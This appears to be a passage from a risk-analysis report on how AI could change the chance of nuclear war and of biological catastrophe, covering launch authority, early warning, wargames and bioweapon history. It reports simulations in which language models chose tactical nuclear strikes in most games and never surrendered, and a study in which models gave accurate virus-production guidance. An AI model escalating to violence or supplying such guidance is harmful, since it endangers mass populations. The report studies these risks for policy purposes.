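If an AI system raised the chance of first use by the same proportion under either leader, it would add ten times as much risk under the reckless one, because the baseline risk there is ten times higher. The example understates the difference between leaders if a reckless one also gets into more crises. Analysts should count a change of leader, like the loss of New START, as part of the baseline and not as an effect of AI.

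### Proposals to limit sole authority

Most current proposals in the United States would restrict a president's power to strike first without changing the power to retaliate. Their supporters argue that a first strike seldom has to happen within minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) says that the vast majority of scenarios would allow time to involve several decision-makers. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

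The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in 2025, would ban spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The journalist David Sirota argues in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that it would also give officers a legal basis for refusing an order.

The text that Sirota quotes may restrict more than its title suggests. A strike counts as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have confirmed that there "has been" a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies. A court or an officer could read this as forbidding a launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. That reading would rule out the kind of launch on a false alarm that worries Perry and Collina.

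Other proposals would require a second person's agreement. A bill from Representative Scott Peters would have the defence secretary certify to Congress that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Betts and Waxman would also require certification from the attorney general, except when the country is under attack.

The value of such a rule depends on how independent the second person is. In the illustration above, if the second person approves every order from a cautious leader but blocks half of those from a reckless one, the average yearly risk falls by about a quarter, from 0.076% to 0.056%. If the second person blocks only one reckless order in ten, the risk falls by 5%. The defence secretary and the attorney general are both presidential appointees, so the smaller effect is quite possible.

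Opponents object that officials might waste time arguing over whether an attack had begun, and that unelected officials would gain a veto over an elected president. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress may limit the president's command of the armed forces in this way. Dumbacher adds that some allies want the United States to keep the option of answering a devastating non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

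The claim that shared decisions would weaken deterrence has less support. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that potential adversaries take a country's nuclear threats less seriously because several people are involved in the decision. They suggest that deliberation might suit every nuclear-armed state, especially since few face a real danger of losing all their weapons in a surprise attack. The case for deliberation is strongest for first strikes outside a major war, when waiting an hour would rarely do much harm.

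Dumbacher expects little progress in Congress, where few members have signed on to the bills. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior defence official, testifying that the Pentagon is increasing the nuclear options available to the president. Extra options do not change who decides, but options for limited strikes could make a first strike easier to justify as proportionate.

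Perry and Collina would rather reduce the time pressure by taking land-based missiles off alert, so that a president could not launch them within minutes of a warning. Weaver objects that the guidance systems of the current missiles were built to run continuously and often fail to restart. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever country finished first might be tempted to strike. Engineers could fix the restarting problem in a new missile, but the danger of a race is harder to remove because it depends on what each government believes the other is doing.

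## What AI changes in nuclear warning, deterrence and launch decisions

AI could enter the launch procedure at several points, and the danger depends heavily on where. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out carries little risk, while software that advises a president during an attack could help start or prevent a war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, who found it unhelpful to be simply for or against AI in nuclear systems. In an essay for the meeting, Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, ranked the possible uses by risk and benefit.

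### Early warning

The American warning system's processing of infrared and radar data is already highly automated. AI could compare a new signal with recordings of earlier launches, or add intelligence about the readiness of the adversary's forces. Long expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk from the existing system.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two American projects. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and look for connections that analysts might miss. These are development projects, so they don't show that AI is already used to assess attack warnings. Agahi adds that AI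 could spot a faulty sensor, but that deciding whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack.

Combining data can also weaken a safeguard, the cross-check between satellites and radars. Suppose, for illustration, that each type of sensor wrongly indicates an attack in one of every 100 ambiguous events. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in one event in 10,000. If a single program interprets both sets of data and mistakes both for an attack in an additional one event per 1,000, false agreement becomes about eleven times as common.

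Even a filter that works well could make the remaining false alarms more dangerous. If a warning system produced 100 false alarms a year and officers passed one in 1,000 to the president, a false alarm would reach the president every ten years on average. If AI removed 90 of the 100, but officers came to trust the system and passed on one in 50 of the rest, a false alarm would reach the president every five years. In this example, the filter lowers the risk only if officers become less than ten times as likely to pass on each remaining false alarm.

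### Advice, planning and cyber defence

American presidents already have a decision aid, the book of strike plans in the "football". Long imagines replacing it in steps: the same pages on a tablet, then links to databases, then a program that suggests information the president may want, and finally one that recommends actions. Each step could save some of the few minutes available. But according to the AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. A program that always answers before the human advisers could therefore have more influence than its formal role suggests.

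Long considers using AI for planning less risky. The US agency that analyses satellite images already uses machine learning for much of the initial sorting, and better targeting data could prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. AI could also help planners draw up new strike options during a crisis. This might give a president a suitable limited option where none existed, which could replace a larger strike or make a first strike easier to order.

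Defenders can use AI to find flaws in command networks before attackers do, but attackers can search with similar tools. An attacker could do harm just by disabling a warning system, without taking control of it, because officers whose screens went blank during a crisis might mistake the failure for the start of an attack.

Public statements give only a rough idea of how far the United States has gone in using AI in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued on uses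 such as the cyber security of nuclear command. These statements can both be right, because Strategic Command analyses large amounts of data, and AI could be integral to that work without assessing attack warnings or advising on launches.

Less is known about other countries. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about published purchases, but a government would probably not publish requests for its most secret projects.

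### The launch decision and the rule of human control

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a launch. There are no data from nuclear wars to train it on, an enemy might manipulate its inputs, and political leaders, especially autocrats, do not willingly give up the most important decision they could ever face.

That last argument is strong for leaders who expect to be alive and in contact with their forces, but weaker for a leader planning for his own death. Long points out that the Soviet Union built the semi-automated Perimeter system partly because it had no clear rules of succession and its leaders did not trust the military. A leader in a similar position today might prefer an AI imitation of himself to a human deputy. Automation may also have strategic appeal. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by the political scientists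 Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said publicly in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. A 2023 bill from Representative Lieu and Senator Markey would have made human oversight mandatory.

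States find it harder to agree on wording that could restrict military systems. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The Russian news site, citing the South China Morning Post, also reported that Russia, China and the US were discussing their own commitment around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

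A promise that a human will decide doesn't specify what information that human will have. Suppose a program wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, and an officer who examines the sensor data separately would reject 90% of those. Together they let through one false alarm in 1,000. Now suppose the officer sees only the program's summary. Because the program has already selected which facts to show, the officer has little basis for disagreeing and rejects only 5% of its mistakes. Nearly one false alarm in 100 then gets through. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second is almost ten times as likely to pass on a false alarm.

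*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warned that officials might come to carry out an AI adviser's proposals with so little thought that the adviser was effectively in charge. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as an example from conventional war of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons could have even less time to check than people choosing targets in a bombing campaign.

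Several proposals from 2026 aim to make human control testable. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for international agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists lists safeguards that a government could adopt alone: strict limits on what each decision aid may do, auditable records, and a new review before software designed for support work is used for a more sensitive task. It also calls for testing officers and software together, including with false alarms. Drills in which the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence would show how often officers catch the mistake. That rate would measure human control much better than a signature on a launch order does.

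Governments would find it harder to check each other, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot see software. Pravda.Ru lists proposals that rely on hardware instead, such as one-way data links that let intelligence reach a command centre without connecting the launch system to an AI network. Inspectors could in principle check such a link without reading secret code, but they would still not know whether the person receiving the intelligence had any independent way to question it.

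### What AI models do in simulated crises

Most experiments on AI and nuclear decisions use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A policy brief on the work, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), says that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harm. That model was not typical of what companies release.

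Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower in six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

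At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

The game's rules explain part of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Victory did not depend on how many people died. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one. At 10%, a game with ten such actions would have a 65% chance of at least one accident.

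Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Two other 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2, with very different results. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to crises written by specialists. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the final move of a game in which a launch guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate.

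| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a superpower for up to 40 turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent, in English | 100% of runs |

The three figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a game contains many decisions and an answer only one. Even so, the model has no single rate of nuclear use. Small changes in wording can change how often it launches. In the version of Touchent's game where the model was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93%. Changing "English" to "Japanese" in that instruction lowered it to 37%.

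Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. The models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An adviser that inconsistent would be a serious problem in a crisis even if its average recommendation were cautious. The models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because real governments have different nuclear policies.

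Comparisons with human players are scarce. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a US-China crisis near Taiwan, and three older OpenAI models simulated similar teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models were more aggressive in some respects, such as their use of a new AI weapon, but also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Their choices were much the same whether the researchers described the team members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models in Payne's games.

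A wargame can show how a model's choices change with the deadline, language or rules, and can expose failures that a buyer should test for, but it cannot give the probability of a real nuclear war. Payne's games begin with a crisis already under way, and a risk estimate must also include the chance that one occurs. More importantly, the model plays the leader in these games, whereas in reality a person would decide and the model might at most advise them. To estimate the added risk, researchers would have to compare the decisions of human teams facing the same crisis with and without AI advice, and even those decisions would be made in a game with no lives at stake.

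### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

AI could also affect the risk of war by making nuclear weapons easier to find and destroy, even if it plays no role in launch decisions. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker who could destroy nearly all of an opponent's weapons first, and stop the rest, would have much less reason to fear retaliation.

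*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things that the attacker would have to achieve at the same time.

| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch on warning | Find software flaws that delay or confuse warning systems | Hacking them outright is unlikely |
| Destroy submarines at sea | Make radar and laser satellites cheaper, and guide underwater drones | Radar detects wakes only in some conditions, and lasers need clear weather |
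| Destroy mobile launchers | Track them with the same satellites | They disperse, so their positions must be up to date |
| Destroy all silos | Speed up work on more accurate missiles | A silo takes almost a direct hit, and its missile can launch quickly |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Make tens of thousands of interceptors in space affordable | The United States dropped a similar plan because of its cost |
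| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Allow smaller warheads that cause less fallout | Leaders may still refuse to start a nuclear war |

Pimpale argues that these steps have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth. If one side's interceptors cost $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the side with the missiles could no longer restore deterrence simply by building more of them.

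Pimpale's own cost figures support a smaller saving. They come from two companies that launch satellites, where research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting the remaining costs, which include materials and physical labour, by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks components would become cheaper too, but there is much less evidence for this.

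The attacker would also have to succeed everywhere at once. If ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. At 99% each, it rises to about 90%, and a single surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to rely on a calculation of whether it would work.

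Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt more generally that the first country to build AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of thinking could completely dominate the others. But they warn that this belief could be dangerous even if it is wrong, because a government that expected a rival to gain such power would have a reason to attack first. Pimpale also expects harm before anyone has built the satellites or interceptors, because frightened governments might enlarge their arsenals, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning.

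AI seems more likely to lead to nuclear war by making governments fear a disarming strike than by making such a strike succeed. That fear would push them towards launching on warning, which makes a country harder to disarm but more exposed to false alarms. It would also leave leaders less time to decide. In the 2013 fault tree for inadvertent war, giving leaders more time cut the median risk by two thirds.

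New missiles could also shorten the time leaders have to decide. AI Frontiers says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance, can cut it from 15–30 minutes to under ten. That probably overstates the loss for a country with warning satellites, which detect the launch whatever route the weapon takes later. But radars might not confirm the attack until near the end of the flight, so leaders would have to wait longer for a second source or act without one.

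### Turning the effects into numbers

Nobody has measured how much AI multiplies the risk of nuclear war, but the 2024 survey allows a rough guess. Experts expected an agreement on AI in nuclear command to reduce the risk by 20%, and superforecasters expected it to reduce the risk by 7%. If the whole reduction came from removing AI, then AI multiplies the risk by $1/0.8=1.25$ using the experts' figure, or $1/0.93\approx1.08$ using the superforecasters'. Those factors would be too high if the agreement also improved relations between governments, and too low if AI added danger outside command systems, for example by tracking submarines.

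An effect on one route to war also has to be scaled down before it applies to the total. If a route accounts for a share $s$ of the baseline risk and AI multiplies the risk along it by $b$, the factor for the total is

$$r=1+s(b-1).$$

If false alarms accounted for a fifth of all nuclear risk, AI that halved the risk from them would lower the total by only 10%. AI would have to multiply the risk from false alarms by six to double the total.

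The survey's two median forecasts for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people are 0.05% and 0.25% a year. The table applies assumed factors to these baselines, which already include some risk from AI. The factors are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumed factor | Change from a 0.05% baseline | Change from a 0.25% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.01 points | −0.05 points |
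| 1.25 | +0.0125 points | +0.0625 points |
| 1.5 | +0.025 points | +0.125 points |
| 2 | +0.05 points | +0.25 points |

If each catastrophe killed 10 million people, the results would range from 5,000 fewer expected deaths a year to 25,000 more. AI would add less risk by doubling the lower baseline than by raising the higher one by a quarter.

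## Estimating the chance of a biological catastrophe without AI

States have used biological weapons in war, cults and criminals have attacked people with germs, and germs have escaped from laboratories. Analysts therefore have more events to count than they do for nuclear war, and nearly all of these events happened before AI could have helped. But most killed few people or none, and nobody has caused a global epidemic on purpose. To estimate the baseline risk of a catastrophe, analysts have to extrapolate from small events to very large ones.

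### State programmes

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list eleven states that ran offensive biological programmes at some time between 1915 and 1994. The table shows the dates they give for four of these states. The results in the table come from two sources. One is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. The other is *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), in which the reviewers Eden, Egert and colleagues debated the book with her.

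| State | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1920–1992 | Several weapons and very large stocks, but none based on genetically engineered germs |
| United States | 1942–1969 | Tested weapons that never suited the armed forces |
| Iraq | 1974–1990 | No working mass-casualty weapon |
| South Africa | 1981–1994 | Assassination weapons only |

The Soviet programme was by far the largest, with tens of thousands of staff. It began 20 years before the American one, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved about as much. After signing the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that its scientists developed germs that resisted treatment. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, none of the engineered germs became a weapon, so the programme failed at some stage between laboratory work and a finished weapon.

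Iraq chose staff for loyalty to the ruling party over scientific skill. It later admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that it never had a working biological weapon. The director of the South African programme had almost no supervision and used its resources for personal gain.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases or possible cases of biological warfare from 1915 to 2000, about one every five years. They halve that rate to 10% a year because many of the cases date from the world wars and most from before the 1972 treaty. In the deadliest case, a Japanese attack in China during the Second World War started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. They put the yearly chance of an attack on that scale, with thousands to tens of thousands of deaths, at 1%. The evidence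 for that figure is weaker than it seems, because their other example of a large event is an anthrax epidemic of suspicious origin with 17,000 human cases, not 17,000 deaths.

Some governments may still have biological weapons programmes. In recent annual reports, the US State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, and has raised concerns about work in China and Iran. All four governments deny the allegations, and little of the evidence is public. Russia has made accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but in 2022 the UN Security Council voted down its proposal for an investigation.

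### Groups and individuals

In 1984 followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed none.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. It had money, trained members and several years without police interference, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it operated more like a state than like most terrorist groups. But its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, which she attributes to secrecy, poor management and the loss of skills, some of which disappeared when the cult moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. In 1995 it used a chemical weapon on the Tokyo underground instead and killed 13 people.

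One group failed despite having ample money and a strong wish to kill. This doesn't show that all such groups would fail, but few groups since have been as well funded or as determined to kill.

The deadliest biological attack by an individual came in autumn 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

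If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider who already had the skill, the equipment and the germ. We can't use the difficulties outsiders face to estimate how often such a person will turn to violence. Biodefence research can raise the insider risk by giving more people access to dangerous germs. Culp (2013) found that new American rules on dangerous pathogens mentioned the insider threat but left regulators with a largely hands-off role.

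Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that found 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. Together these come to about two a year, but many were hoaxes or threats. The crimes killed one person in total, and the 2001 anthrax letters were the only terrorist incident that killed anyone.

### Accidents

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, writes that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the outbreak did not keep spreading.

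An influenza virus that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977, first in China and the Soviet Union, and spread around the world. It was so similar to strains from about 1950 that it had probably been stored in a freezer since then. Specialists disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a vaccine trial that went wrong, and a natural origin is hard to exclude completely. A common estimate is that it killed about 700,000 people, though most infections were mild.

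This dispute has a large effect on the base rate. If no epidemic caused by people has killed more than 100,000 in the 81 years since 1945, Laplace's rule gives a 1.2% chance of one in the next year. Counting the 1977 flu doubles that to 2.4%. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed, and attributing both to laboratories gives 3.6%. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack.

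Gryphon Scientific worked forwards from the ways an accident could happen. It looked at research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and put the chance that an accident in such work in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. It also judged deliberate misuse of the research about as serious a risk as accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double the figure for that reason, then multiply it by four on the assumption that three quarters of the research happens in other countries:

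$$(0.002\%\text{ to }0.1\%)\times2\times4=0.016\%\text{ to }0.8\%\text{ a year}.$$

The top of the range is 50 times the bottom, and the range covers only one kind of research. The risk of an ordinary laboratory accident, or of a botched vaccine trial like the one some specialists suspect took place in 1977, would be additional.

### Why deliberate epidemics are so rare

As far as anyone knows, no attack since 1945 has started a contagious epidemic. Few people want to cause one, because an epidemic can't be aimed and may kill the attacker's own supporters, while explosives are cheaper and work on a chosen day. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks today's terrorist groups make this comparison all the time. Even fewer people have both the desire to start an epidemic and the skill, and they must still get through several steps without failing or being caught.

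*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagrees about motive. It argues that attacks have been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people would want a catastrophe if the means were widely available. Aum was not the only group with such aims. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe R.I.S.E., which wanted to destroy most of humanity to protect nature. But there have been only a handful of such groups in half a century, and nobody knows how many others would have formed if success had looked easier.

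Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, turn this reasoning into a risk chain. An actor must pass through $N$ steps between wanting an attack and carrying it out. More powerful actors, meaning those with more skill and resources, are more likely to pass each step, along an S-shaped curve that rises from nearly zero to nearly one. Powerful actors are also much rarer. In a simplified version with a few types of actor instead of a continuous range, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

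$$E=\sum_j n_j\,w_j\,s_j^{\,N},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of actors of type $j$, $w_j$ is the share who try in that year, and $s_j$ is their chance of passing each step.

Suppose that for every capable state there are 100 organised groups and 10,000 individuals. Individuals have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, groups 50% and the state 90%, and all are equally willing to try. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Sandberg and Nelson found.

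| Steps required | Successful attacks by individuals | By groups | By the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 82% | 15% |
| 10 | Almost none | 22% | 78% |

When an attack requires many steps, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If something removes steps, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) adds that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the chance of success most. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success and a fifth has a 1% chance, making all four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance by only about half, while raising the hard step to 10% would multiply it by ten.

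The result is less robust to assumptions about intent. A government has a population to protect and is easier to retaliate against than a group. If, for these reasons, the state in the table were 100 times less willing to try than a group, groups would account for 97% of the successes in a ten-step chain. The model is therefore a good guide to which actors could cause an epidemic, but judging whom to fear most also requires judging who would want to cause one.

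Cassidy Nelson has since argued, with the former Pentagon official Rebecca Hersman, that AI companies pay too much attention to the lone terrorist with a virus. Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* as writing that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". History supports them at least on states, since state attacks have caused nearly all known deaths from biological weapons.

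### How much depends on hands-on skill

Any estimate of $s_j$ for people without training depends on how much tacit knowledge matters, which is disputed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that it was decisive in past programmes, together with the organisation that lets a team build it up and share it. Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at an institute in Russia for production at a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and full written instructions but still needed five years. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the staff made little progress until the original scientists came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years, and the result differed from the Russian original.

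She argues that a team holds some of this knowledge collectively, so no individual could have all of it and it is lost when the team splits up. Her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the basis for her book of the same name, adds that secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads inside a programme. A group hiding from the police would have this problem as well as its lack of skill.

In the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. They cite the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses for the bomb he set off in Oslo in 2011, as well as past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they list the elements of success in technical projects that a language model can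 describe. They then questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus used as a test case.

Each argument is weak where the other is strong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on detailed histories of real biological programmes, but only five of them. The failed programmes suffered from bad management, secrecy and lack of expertise all at once, so it is hard to say which of these stopped them. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist in the roundtable, admires the book but notes that the Soviet programme was too dysfunctional to be a good test of what genetic engineering can do.

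Hymans objects that the book never sets a clear test of success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she counts something as a weapon only if it can be delivered in a way that causes mass casualties, and that the Sverdlovsk anthrax was still under development. This answers the point about definitions but makes the book less useful for estimating risk, because even an unfinished product killed at least 66 people. Hymans also suspects that a weapon meant only to kill many people is easier to make than one fit for a battlefield, which has to be predictable and safe for the side using it. If so, the armed forces' disappointment with their weapons is weak evidence that terrorists would fail.

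Brent and McKelvey's evidence is closer to the danger people now worry about, a small number of attackers with good instructions. But a bomb is made from chemicals, which behave much the same from one day to the next, while living organisms are sensitive to handling and can change as they grow. Nobody did laboratory work in the test with the AI models, and the people asking the questions could recognise a correct answer, which a beginner often cannot. The test shows only that the models can give accurate instructions, which Stepnogorsk also had.

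The argument that tacit knowledge matters is therefore strong for large weapons programmes and weaker for a small team that wants to start an epidemic. Even for a small team, Brent and McKelvey show that words can replace some of the skill but don't show how much. Neither argument is based on the direct test, which would be to watch untrained people attempt the laboratory work with and without help.

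Old predictions about amateur biology don't settle how likely a catastrophe is without AI. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off", and a 2008 claim that people of average intelligence might one day create new organisms in a garage. No amateur has caused an epidemic since. That could mean the skill is still hard to acquire, or that hardly any amateurs want to cause one.

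### The American assessments and attackers who adapt

The US government has tried to calculate the risk of bioterrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of 28 biological agents, which it planned to repeat and use to guide spending on defence. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains the method. An event tree divided an attack into 17 stages. Most were choices by the attacker, and the rest were opportunities for the authorities to notice or stop the attack. Specialists supplied thousands of probabilities, each depending on earlier stages. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with the expected deaths. It repeated the calculation 500 times with different values drawn from the specialists' ranges.

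DHS then divided every result by an unpublished constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to one. A reader could see that one agent carried twice the risk of another, but not how large either risk was, so the assessment gives no value for the baseline $p_0$. The committee wrote that this step "damages the results irreparably" for decisions about managing risk.

In its full review in 2008, the National Academies committee also found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and a model far more detailed than the data could support. It advised the government not to use the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults. DHS protested that this was in "stark contrast" to the committee's interim report, which DHS had understood to call the method adequate but incomplete. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, objected instead that the process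 took little account of what was known about real adversaries' intentions and abilities, and so could not be used to compare bioterrorism with other threats.

The deepest disagreement was over whether to treat an attacker's choices as chance events. A terrorist may look for the weakest safeguard, which makes an attack different from a pump failure in a nuclear power station. Suppose an attacker can choose between two methods, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with a 15% chance. An analyst who assigns fixed probabilities of 70% and 30% to the two choices gets an overall chance of success of 18.5%. Suppose the government then spends heavily on defending against the first method and cuts its chance of success to 5%.

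| How the analyst treats the choice | Before the new defence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed odds of 70% and 30% | 18.5% | 8% |
| The attacker picks the better method | 20% | 15% |

Assuming fixed odds, the spending appears to reduce the risk by more than half, but against an attacker who adapts, it reduces the risk by a quarter. The National Academies committee recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries and having teams of specialists play the attacker and try to win.

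That approach can err in the opposite direction by overestimating attackers, who in reality don't know their chances and often choose badly. Aum spent years on biological weapons that didn't work. DHS defended the use of probabilities, attaching to its reply a poll of risk analysts and a review of earlier studies that had applied probabilities to intelligent adversaries. For a rough baseline over the next few years, a fixed probability is a reasonable summary of how attackers behave under present defences. It becomes misleading when an analyst uses it to predict what happens after those defences or the available technology change.

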